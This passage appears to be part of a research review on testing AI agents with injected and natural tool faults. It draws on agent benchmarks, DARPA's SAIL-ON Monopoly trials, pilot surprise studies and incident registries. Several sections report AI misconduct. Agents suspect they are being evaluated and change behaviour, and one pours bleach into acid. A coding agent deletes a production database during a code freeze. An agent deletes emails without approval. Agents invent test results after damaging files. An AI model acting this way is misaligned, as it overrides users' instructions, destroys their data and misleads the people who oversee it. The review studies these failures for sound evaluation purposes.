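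In silent faults, the artificial part is usually the value itself. Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer in search results with three kinds of wrong answer. Agents adopted 68.0% of those that were once correct or easily confused with the right one, 36.9% of those that were invented names or implausible numbers, and 12.6% of those that answered an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor. A tester who used only unrelated answers would conclude that agents resist most bad search results, even though they accept about two-thirds of the plausible ones. The figures don't show whether agents that rejected a wrong answer suspected tampering or just thought it was wrong.

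Explicit faults raise a different problem, because the same error text can reach a model in several ways. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested how much this matters on 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so a difference between paired runs comes from the delivery. Each scored scenario had one correct next step:

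- after a temporary error, repeat the call
- after an error that names a bad value, correct the value and call again
- after an error that the agent can't fix, such as a refused permission, stop and tell the user

The first study put the error either in the tool's reply, as usual, or in a note in the user's message that also replaced the record of the failed call. When the error was in the tool's reply, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. With the note, those five almost always took the right step after temporary and correctable errors. However, the note made two models worse at stopping when they should.

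In the second study, the note also advised the model on what to do next. With the ordinary tool reply, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of the errors it couldn't fix. That rate fell to 2% when the note replaced the failed call, but was 100% when the failed call stayed in place and the same note followed in a new user message.

Woo and colleagues' results show that a tester can't treat an error message as the same fault wherever it appears. This matters for injectors that replace a tool's result with a generic error string. The results don't show that one form of delivery seemed more artificial to the models than another, because the study measured the models' next action rather than their suspicion.

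An injected error string may not be handled the way a real error would be. Some agent frameworks flag a failed call, add advice or retry it before the model has to respond. A plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times. If the injector writes "Error: timeout" into a reply that the framework treats as successful, the framework may do none of this. The test would then measure how the model responds to a raw string without the help it would have when deployed.

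A generic string may also omit the information that determines the right response. "Tool call failed" could describe a dropped connection, a misspelt airport code or a refused permission. In a third study, Woo and colleagues built software that recognises error types from their wording and adds matching advice. They based its rules on the error texts of real programming languages, libraries and protocols, and finalised them before looking at ToolMaze. The software gave correct advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. This low coverage is weak evidence that ToolMaze's messages are unlike those of real software, because the software is designed to give no advice on ambiguous errors, such as a missing file.

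Even with this coverage, the advice raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

Copying error messages from the real tool would avoid some of these problems. When a language model simulates the tools, a tester can check its output against the real tool's. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that simulate tools, instructs its grader to compare each simulated reply with the real one, including whether the error message has the right format.

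### Settings that look like a test

Even a realistic fault may not surprise an agent that already suspects a test. The most detailed recent figures on such suspicion come from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark for models that control robots. Its tasks give an otherwise harmless instruction that something in the scene makes dangerous, such as a request to light a candle that stands under a curtain. They contain no injected tool faults. Six models attempted each task in four single-turn settings, where they gave one answer to the original request, and two closed-loop settings, where they issued commands one at a time and saw the results.

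A separate model read the reasoning for signs that the robot's model suspected an evaluation. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, it found such signs in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. A revised prompt and a second classifier gave similar rates. The rates differ greatly between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed suspicion in 39% of its episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in none, but Claude's reasoning is available only as summaries. The two GPT models rarely returned reasoning, so little can be said about them.

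DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models showed gaps in the same direction. These comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that suspicion makes a model behave better, and differences between settings explain much of DeepSeek's gap. DeepSeek was most suspicious when chatting about an imagined robot (61% of episodes), where it chose the unsafe action in only 2% of episodes. In the simulator, it was suspicious in 29% of episodes and acted unsafely in 80%. If suspicion had no effect within any setting, the mix of settings alone would produce unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without, a difference of 9 points, or over half of the 15-point gap.

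Alt also concludes that suspicion does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour bleach into acid, and did so.

Suspicion could also make an agent more careless. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers tests of data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, reports that agents that seemed aware of the simulation sometimes carried out harmful actions while warning against them in the "real world". The paper attributes much of this awareness to the design of the tools. A booking agent that believes its payment tool is a dummy might retry a charge that it would otherwise have checked first.

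Testers can remove some of the clues that reveal a test. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents look after the crew of a simulated habitat, and early versions realised it was a simulation. The clock stood still between tool calls, the sensors had placeholder names, and one agent read implementation files outside its workspace. After the researchers corrected the environment, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only 3 of 672 episodes, and no agent in those episodes claimed to be in one. The researchers acknowledge that the corrections changed what agents wrote but can't guarantee that agents believed the habitat was real.

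Agents can also suspect a test when they are not in one. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute on agents that were acting on the real internet with real people. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence against it. A strange failure in deployment could perhaps prompt the same reasoning, so a test that raises no suspicion at all might not match deployment either.

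As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often agents suspect that a particular tool fault was injected. SayDo offers a rough parallel, because each hazardous task has a harmless version with the same instruction. Adding up the counts for the three open-weight models, whose full reasoning is visible, gives these rates of suspicion:

| Setting | Harmless version | Hazardous version |
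| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-turn | 20% | 25% |
| Closed loop | 3% | 9% |

In the single-turn settings, most of the suspicion appeared without any hazard, so the setting probably caused it. In the closed loop, which is closer to how agents work, suspicion was rare without the hazard and three times as common with it. Comparing clean and faulty runs in the same way would show how much suspicion an injected fault adds.

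The timing of a planted event may affect whether an agent suspects a test, too. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks first. A tool that breaks on the agent's first call might also arouse suspicion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Faults seen in training

A model could also learn to expect a fault if its training data included a published benchmark or a discussion of it. Alt acknowledges that this could happen with a public benchmark and that developers could optimise for the benchmark, and is building a set of unpublished tasks. There seems to be no direct evidence that any model recognises a published tool fault from training.

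There is indirect evidence that training agents on faults can change their behaviour, though not reliably. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which trained agents on injected execution errors and raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%. When Yang and colleagues trained three models with corrupted search results, the largest fall in adoption of such results was 4.7 points. For one model, training on examples of resisting bad results raised adoption by almost 10 points. Neither experiment separates recognising a familiar fault from handling faults better in general. A tester could do so by comparing an agent's performance on a published fault and a new one of the same type and difficulty, since only an agent that relies on familiarity should do worse on the new one.

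## Trials with unannounced changes: game-playing agents and airline pilots

Testing an agent on faults its developers have never seen requires somebody else to write them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) arranged this in SAIL-ON, a research programme on how AI copes with novelty. Some teams built agents to play games such as Monopoly, and a separate team secretly changed the games. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the procedure their evaluation team at the University of Southern California used around 2020.

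The agents predate today's language-model agents. They relied on planning, probability, hand-written rules and sometimes reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). We can't infer anything about current models from their scores, but the procedure would work with any agent.

### How the evaluators hid the change

In Monopoly, four players move around a board by rolling two dice, buy properties and charge each other rent. A player who owns every property of one colour can build on them, which raises the rent steeply. The last player who isn't bankrupt wins.

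The evaluators' simulator, GNOME, can alter almost any part of this. A test ran as follows:

1. A development team handed over a finished agent, and the evaluators checked that it ran without crashing.
2. The agent played a tournament, which is a series of games, against three simpler agents with fixed strategies.
3. The ordinary rules applied until game k. The evaluators varied k between tournaments and kept it from the developers.
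4. From game k onwards, the evaluators made the same change at the start of every game. They didn't announce it, and the agent couldn't go offline to retrain.
5. The agent sent a signal once it was confident that something had changed.
6. The evaluators repeated the tournament several times for each change.

In one example, a tournament has 40 games and the change starts at game k = 10, so the agent plays 9 ordinary games and 31 changed ones. If it normally wins three-quarters of its games, its win rate over the nine ordinary games has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A single tournament is therefore weak evidence of whether the change hurt the agent's performance.

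The evaluators had 45 to 50 hidden changes of three kinds. Attribute changes alter something already in the game, such as a rent or a colour. Class changes add a new kind of thing, such as another type of building. Representation changes rearrange the game, for example by scrambling the board.

Two changes that look alike can have very different effects. In Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only dark-blue properties, so a player normally needs both before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each property becomes a complete colour group and its owner can build on it immediately. If both turn lime green, they still form one group, so play is essentially unchanged. A loaded die is harder to notice than a new colour because it can be detected only from the results of many rolls. It is the game's closest equivalent to a silent fault.

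### Why the developers didn't write the changes

A developer who knows that the test will add a third die can write code for three dice. They can also build several versions of an agent and submit the one that happens to play best with three dice, which biases the result even without special code or intent to cheat. In both cases, the agent may score well on that change but cope poorly with others. The evaluators therefore kept their own generator of changes private and published a different one for practice.

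This kind of secrecy is hard to maintain over repeated trials. The evaluators periodically released some of the changes they had used, to help the teams improve, and couldn't hide those again. Teams that stayed in the programme presumably also learned what kinds of changes the evaluators tended to make.

The software could also reveal a change. Kejriwal and Thomas asked the teams to act in good faith by using only their model of the game and what a player could observe, not clues in the code or data format. The fault header that Iannillo and colleagues attach to injected responses is a clue of this kind.

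The developers also knew that some change was coming and designed their agents to look for one. The evaluators hid only its type and timing. An airline's booking agent usually gets no such warning before a tool starts losing updates.

### Scoring detection and performance

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, who built one of the agents, list the evaluators' three main measures:

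- Win rate before the change.
- Detection accuracy. This is the share of trials in which the agent signalled the change without first raising a false alarm.
- Reaction performance. This is the agent's win rate after the change, divided by a baseline agent's win rate before it.

An agent that signals at the start of every tournament earns no credit for detection accuracy. But if every tournament contains a change, an agent can ignore the board, signal in the last game and always be right. The evaluators also recorded how quickly the agent signals, which makes this trick less useful. Including some tournaments without a change would expose it.

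Reaction performance is a poor measure of damage because it compares two different agents. A strong agent can get much worse after a change and still score well against a weak baseline. Measuring the damage requires comparing the same agent's performance before and after the change.

### What the Monopoly agents noticed

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent looked one move ahead. It estimated the value of each possible position from the current rents, prices and dice probabilities, which it stored as adjustable numbers. When it detected a new rent, it could use that figure in the same calculation. The agent won 76.5% of games under the ordinary rules, in trials of 100 games each.

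| Change | Difficulty | Trials in which the agent detected it | Games won after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | Easy | 90.3% | 70.5% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| Class | Easy | 40.0% | 71.1% |
| Class | Medium | 46.7% | 64.9% |
| Class | Hard | 48.0% | 28.9% |
| Representation | Easy | 52.0% | 75.0% |
| Representation | Medium | 32.0% | 78.1% |
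| Representation | Hard | 32.0% | 81.6% |

Detection rates ranged from 32% to 90% and depended much more on the kind of change than on the difficulty label. The agent probably did best on attributes because it kept a list of their expected values and could read many of the current ones directly from the game. A test that changed only rents and prices would have greatly overstated its ability to notice change.

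How often the agent detected a change was a poor guide to how well it played afterward. It detected only a third of the hard representation changes but won more games after them than under the ordinary rules. Those changes may have been harmless, or may have hurt its opponents more than they hurt the agent.

The agent noticed almost half of the changes in the hard class, but its win rate fell to 28.9%, close to the 25% expected for each of four equal players. Another team's agent won 43.2% of games after the same class of changes, although no other team detected more than 24% of them. An evaluator who measured only detection would have wrongly ranked the first agent above the second.

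### A later agent with near-perfect detection

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later evaluation involving several of the same researchers. This time the secrecy applied to both sides. The developers didn't know the changes, and the evaluators didn't know how the agent worked, so the evaluators couldn't tailor the changes to help or hinder it, even unintentionally.

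The evaluators used more than 60 changes and ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The changes now concerned actions, interactions and relations. For example, a player might be allowed to choose to stay in jail or to lend money to another player, or be required to build evenly across a colour group. The evaluators tested each kind of change at three levels of difficulty. The agent detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of kind and difficulty and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms.

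The agent predicted the next state of the game and compared the prediction with what happened. Suppose a player with $500 pays the jail fine, which is normally $50. The agent predicts a balance of $450 but observes $477. It then tries possible fines until one matches, and infers that the fine is now $23.

Detection was far better than in 2021, but the types of changes were different and the developers had more experience with the programme, so we can't credit the improvement to the new method alone.

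The agent missed some changes because their effects appear only when a player does a particular thing. For example, if the rule about building evenly applies to the green properties, which are expensive, an agent that never owns the whole green group never encounters it. Similarly, Iannillo's agents in ChaosLLM avoided a hanging tool by not calling it. Kraishan excluded such runs from the analysis, whereas the SAIL-ON evaluators counted them as detection failures.

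The win rates are harder to interpret. Thai and colleagues report them relative to a baseline of 65%. Converted back, they range from 79 to 98% before the change and from 74 to 99% after it. The agent was playing ordinary Monopoly in all nine combinations before the change, so the 19-point spread in those results is probably mostly noise. The largest fall after a change was about 7 points, much less than that spread.

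An internal experiment gives better evidence that adapting helped. The developers ran their agent with and without the part that handles changes:

| Kind of change | Games won with the component | Games won without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

The developers ran this comparison themselves, without the secrecy of the external evaluation. In it, an agent that couldn't adapt still won most of its games, so many of the changes can't have mattered much.

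Near-perfect detection is unlikely to carry over to a booking agent. Monopoly has a complete set of written rules, so an agent can work out exactly how much money a player should have. A booking agent has no such rulebook for an airline's systems. If a fare is $40 higher than an hour ago, the tool may be broken or the airline may have raised the price.

A rule change and a silent fault can also call for opposite responses. An agent should accept that the jail fine is now $23 and plan around it, but believing an update tool that falsely confirms a new flight is fault adoption. An agent that learns to accept every surprise as a new rule would do well in SAIL-ON and badly with silent faults.

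SAIL-ON also had no matching condition in which the developers knew the changes, so its results can't show how much the secrecy mattered. Researchers have made that kind of comparison with airline pilots, although the people surprised were the pilots taking the test rather than developers.

### Pilots in practised and unfamiliar emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, often the same ones in the same form. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effect of this practice in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a realistic simulator, first as they knew them from training and then in unfamiliar circumstances.

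*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) reports that all eighteen pilots responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised. When the same emergencies took an unfamiliar form, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. An airline that tested only the practised form would have missed this problem.

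Geven's explanation is that predictable drills don't require pilots to recognise an emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail only has to remember the procedure. In a real flight, the pilot first has to work out from a noise, a turn and a few instruments that an engine has failed. Similarly, an agent that reads "tool unavailable" doesn't have to notice that a result is wrong.

However, the experiment made the emergencies less expected and also changed their form, and the new form may have been harder to recognise even for an alert pilot. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, add that Casner's team reported no manipulation check, a measurement of whether the unexpected events surprised the pilots.

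### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman and colleagues put twenty airline pilots through the same aerodynamic stall twice in a moving simulator, changing almost nothing except what the pilots expected. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. The simulator caused the stall with a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while adjusting the trim to raise the nose without the pilots' knowledge.

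In one condition, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, they led the pilots to believe that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about spatial disorientation, meaning illusions of movement in flight. Just before the landmark, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale at the lower right of the cockpit, and then the stall began. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

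The researchers scored four steps based on the US aviation regulator's recovery procedure:

| Step | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

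No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, and the average loss of height from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. All the pilots recovered in both conditions without coming near a critical safety limit, so a test that recorded only whether they recovered would have found no effect of surprise.

The manipulation worked, since the pilots' average rating of their own surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10. But pilots were asked for a sickness rating only in the surprise condition, which took their eyes off the instruments. Landman and colleagues accept that this probably affected measures such as response time. Pilots may have spent some of the extra two seconds looking back at the display. Asking for the rating in both conditions would have been a cleaner design.

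### Practising with predictable or varied failures

In 2018, several of the same researchers published an experiment that tested whether a different kind of practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them knew little about. The researchers assigned the pilots mostly at random but moved three experienced ones to balance the groups.

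Both groups flew 14 practice runs: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four with an engine failure. The predictable group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated near-identical runs. The varied group heard only that something would fail, and got the explanation after the first run of each pair. Its failures alternated between types, and the researchers varied the timing, the affected side of the aircraft and the wind.

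The surprise test followed, at a different airport with a shorter runway. During take-off, the right engine slowly lost most of its power. Later, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling each problem in flight, but the experiment had not yet required them to land with a failing engine. With one strong engine and one weak one, a slow aircraft starts to roll and its control surfaces can no longer stop the roll, so the pilot has to land fast or use very little power.

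| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Time spent using unequal power to steer, after the rudder failure | 46% | 18% |

Throttle use may explain why the landings differed. Three pilots from the predictable group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls, which made the roll worse. The varied group also found the failures easier to understand. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the faults, so the varied group's advantage seems to have come from knowing how the aircraft would behave.

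Two control tests make other explanations less likely. In one, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low, a surprise unrelated to the practice. The groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem or how surprised they were, so the varied group hadn't simply got used to surprises. In the other test, given before and after the practice, the pilots landed with a rudder failure they knew about. Both groups' handling improved by about the same amount.

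With ten pilots in each group, these control tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. For the main result, the 95% confidence intervals for the landing rate are about 60 to 98% in the varied group and 6 to 51% in the other group. Varied practice very probably helped, but the true gap could be much smaller than the observed 70 points.

We also can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered, because the varied group had less warning, more variation and a more mixed order all at once. A tester who randomises only when a fault occurs is copying one of these differences, and it may not be the one that had the effect.

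### Surprise, startle and the event itself

More recent work suggests that "surprise" covers at least two responses. Surprise in the narrow sense is a mismatch between what people expect and what happens. Startle is a bodily reaction, with a flinch and a racing heart, to something sudden or threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios, including a lightning strike and a failed display, while clicking a button to sort spoken numbers into odd and even.

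For each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, the pilots answered the number task 49 milliseconds later. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. In the stall experiment, the pilots' ratings of startle had risen along with their surprise, so startle may account for part of that result. But reacting to spoken numbers is very different from recovering an aircraft, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much rethinking. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator and in no danger.

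Chen and colleagues compared different events, so they had to separate the pilots' reactions from the demands of each event statistically. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) also compared different events in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*. In their first experiment, 27 trainee pilots strayed further from their set speed, height and heading after an unexpected stall than after an unexpected instrument failure. Unlike an instrument failure, a stall pushes an aircraft off its course whatever the pilot does, so the difference may come partly from the fault itself.

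Peng and colleagues found larger effects of urgency in a second experiment with a less familiar aircraft, but that experiment also used different trainees and an engine failure instead of a stall. They also note that some earlier comparisons of expected and unexpected events found a clear loss of performance and others found none. The stall experiment is easier to interpret than most because each pilot faced the same fault in both conditions.

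### Varying expectation with an AI agent

The pilots' results don't apply directly to AI agents. There is no reason to think a language model has a startle response, so the extra two seconds have no obvious counterpart. The 2018 experiment also compared two kinds of training, so it doesn't show that an unpredictable test better predicts performance in deployment.

During practice, though, the varied group took longer to identify the rudder failures, largely because the other pilots already knew what was going to fail. An examiner who judged the groups by those times would have preferred the other group, which later did worse.

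The design of the stall experiment is easier to transfer. The tester keeps the fault the same and varies whether the agent expects it. For the booking agent, a tester could suppress the same update in two sets of runs and add a warning about unreliable tools to the prompt in only one set. The tester also needs runs without the fault, both with and without the warning, because a warning can change how an agent behaves when nothing is wrong.

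Suppose that without a warning the agent completes 90% of clean tasks and 40% of faulty ones, and that with a warning it completes 85% and 70%. The fault then lowers the completion rate by 50 points when the agent isn't expecting it and by 15 when it is. The warning therefore reduces the fault's effect by 35 points, but it also lowers the completion rate on clean tasks by 5 points. Zhu and colleagues make this kind of comparison in ToolMaze, with warned and unwarned runs.

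Comparing announced and unannounced changes is easier with a model than with a pilot. Landman and colleagues could surprise each pilot only once, and they needed an elaborate cover story. A model that keeps no memory between runs can be tested under both conditions hundreds of times.

The manipulation check is harder with AI agents than with pilots. Pilots can say afterwards how surprised they were, but a model's answer may not reflect what it expected at the time, and asking before the fault would reveal the test. A tester can search the agent's visible reasoning for signs that it expected a fault or suspected a test, but an agent may expect a fault without mentioning it.

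## Records of failures that nobody planned

People planned even the hidden changes to Monopoly. Natural failures, which nobody injects, can have causes that no tester has considered, and several research teams have begun to collect these failures.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, from 2022 to early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and legal records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Every record needs a source that the researchers could open and a quotation that supports it. One curator assigned the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

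| Type of event | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm means that a real party suffered a consequence. A demonstration that an attack would work doesn't count.

The 92 safety failures are the closest match to natural failures, but fewer than half involve language models or other generative AI acting on their own. The AI system itself acted in 82 of them, and the paper's breakdown implies that 44 of those 82 involved non-generative AI, mostly controlling physical machines. In the other 38, a generative system acted and no attacker was involved, and 34 of these resulted in realised harm.

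The recorded failures include agents running destructive shell commands, publishing things without being asked, and controlling physical machines incorrectly. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

Kumar and colleagues argue that tests built around attackers don't exercise such failures. They examined the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and found that every case hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. They recommend tests with no attacker that vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery. Their argument is true of InjecAgent almost by definition, because that benchmark exists to test hidden instructions. They didn't audit any benchmark that injects ordinary tool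 faults, so the registry alone doesn't show whether those benchmarks have the same gap.

### What the fault lists leave out

The fault mix that Rabanser and colleagues assumed consists mostly of temporary tool errors. The mix that Iannillo and colleagues mined from issue threads is harsher, but it too consists of ways in which a tool can fail. In the Replit case, the database apparently did what the agent told it to, so altering a tool's reply wouldn't reproduce that failure.

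*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews nine reported incidents. In one, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta without her approval. She attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. If she is right, the fault was in the agent's own record of its instructions. A tester could imitate this fault by deleting one instruction from a summary, but someone would first have to think of it.

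The platform that runs the agent can also cause problems. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether restarts, replacements and shutdowns, which are routine on such platforms, can break agents that are otherwise working correctly. For example, a booking agent might lose its notes in a restart just after charging a customer's card. Xu's crash tests cover part of this problem, but most lists of tool faults omit it.

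At least one effect of scripted faults also occurs in real use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces the causes of 22 incidents during eight weeks in one continuously running agent system. It describes a pattern in which an error from another component enters the model's context and the model turns it into fluent, plausible text. Kaynar and colleagues provoked something similar by injecting truncated replies. Because the incidents all come from a single system, they don't show how widespread the pattern is.

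Incident reports also describe how agents behave after their own mistakes, which few of the fault tests measure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. People would rarely report a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed within a minute, so these figures probably understate how often agents notice their mistakes.

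### Why incident counts aren't failure rates

In the registry, 95% of the safety failures involved realised harm. The share among all such failures could be much lower if harmful ones are more likely to become public. Suppose agents make 1,000 unprovoked errors and 50 of them cause harm. If half of the harmful errors become public but only one in 500 of the others does, a registry will contain about 25 harmful errors and two harmless ones. About 93% of its records will then involve harm, even though only 5% of the errors caused any.

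The registry's other percentages also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues left out the largest source, an independent research site, the share rose to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it was 40%. Working safeguards are hard to see in this kind of data because people seldom report prevented accidents. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

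Like the issue threads, the registry doesn't record the total number of tasks agents attempted, so its 38 failures could be alarming if there were 10,000 tasks or remarkably few if there were ten billion. Kumar and colleagues accept that their data can't estimate failure rates or rank vendors, and they disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

Incident records are a good source of ideas for tests. A failure mechanism is worth testing if it has happened even once, but how often it appears in a registry is a poor guide to how much testing it deserves.

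### A robot that couldn't recharge

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world settings, based a test on one of its own accidents. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a small wheeled robot through commands such as "drive", "dock" and "take photo". During early development, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control, the charging dock malfunctioned as the robot's battery was running down.

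The model's first replies were sensible. It reported that docking had timed out and that the battery was at 19%, and it recommended that a person check the dock. But it kept receiving the same instruction to dock, and after more than 20 attempts it was writing pages of distressed and often comic text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking.

The published trace suggests that there were problems besides the dock. The battery level, voltage and current were the same on the second attempt as on about the twenty-fifth, so either the readings were stale or the attempts followed one another very quickly. The surrounding program apparently repeated its instruction even after the model had asked for human help. The model also numbered its attempts, which implies that it could see its earlier replies and build on them. Any of these could have contributed to the failure, but one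 incident isn't enough to tell which did.

Sharrock and colleagues couldn't recreate the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing close to the earlier monologue. They then staged a related situation by letting the battery run low and leading the model to believe that the charger was broken, and tested whether it would disclose confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, possibly without understanding that the content was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the image but revealed where the laptop was.

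The accident revealed a behaviour that nobody had planned to test, but it can't show how common the behaviour is or what triggered it. The staged version can be repeated with any model, but it tested disclosure under pressure, whereas the accident involved an action that failed repeatedly. Sharrock and colleagues also don't describe any matching runs with a full battery and a working charger, so we can't tell whether the pressure affected either model's reply.

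Failing to recreate the original behaviour is only weak evidence that newer models don't have it, because the attempts may have lacked a condition that mattered in the accident, such as the unchanging readings. A tester would have to vary the dock, the readings and the repeated instruction separately to find out which conditions matter, ideally on the original model as well as on newer ones.

### Tests on live services

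Testers can also observe natural failures as they happen, without writing the faults or deciding when they occur. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real tool servers, which gave access to services such as web search, maps and financial data. These services impose their own rate limits, return temporary errors and sometimes expect a different data format from the one the agent uses.

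The best model passed 82.2% of the tasks and the weakest 40.2%. Another language model diagnosed the failed runs and attributed 10.3% of the failures to poor recovery from an error. There were about 6,900 failures in 20,000 runs, so failed recovery was the main problem in roughly 700 runs, or 3.5%. We can't calculate a recovery rate from these figures without also knowing how many runs met an error and succeeded anyway.

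Shares of failures can also mislead when we compare models:

| Model | Failed tasks | Share due to failed recovery | Approximate number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 209 | 12.0% | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 598 | 5.7% | 34 |

Opus had far fewer failures overall than Haiku and lost fewer tasks to poor recovery, although it seems worse at recovering going by the third column.

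This realism makes the test impossible to repeat exactly. The published scores reflect how the services behaved in May 2026. Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each tool server, but they cannot control the outside services behind it. A provider can change its rate limits, login rules or data format without notice, which could make a task impossible or trivially easy.

Unplanned failures also make it harder to tell whether a difference in score comes from the agents or from the conditions each one faced. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which concerns agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, notes that the same fault can appear differently in two live runs. Suppose one booking agent runs at noon and hits a rate limit, while another runs at midnight and doesn't. Repeating the test many times gives a better average, but the comparison stays unfair if the first agent always runs at noon.

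A tester can recover some control by logging live errors and replaying them as scripted faults, much as *AgentCheck* replays stored responses. The timing and wording of these faults would then come from a real service, except on calls that the original agent never made.

### From text to a simulator to a robot

In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) based some of their repeatable faults on failures they had seen in simulation. Their agent controls a robot that finds, photographs and operates objects. They tested it in a text version of each scene, in a simulator called Habitat that adds camera images and movement, and on a real four-legged robot.

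The main list of injected faults was used only in the text version. Some of these faults, such as a blocked route, came with an error message. Others came with none, as when the robot reported reaching a viewpoint but was at the wrong one.

To compare text with simulation, Hübel and colleagues ran four control methods on 39 tasks, three times each, using a model with 9 billion parameters. This gave 468 pairs of runs:

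| | Succeeded in Habitat | Failed in Habitat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded in text | 168 | 125 |
| Failed in text | 20 | 155 |

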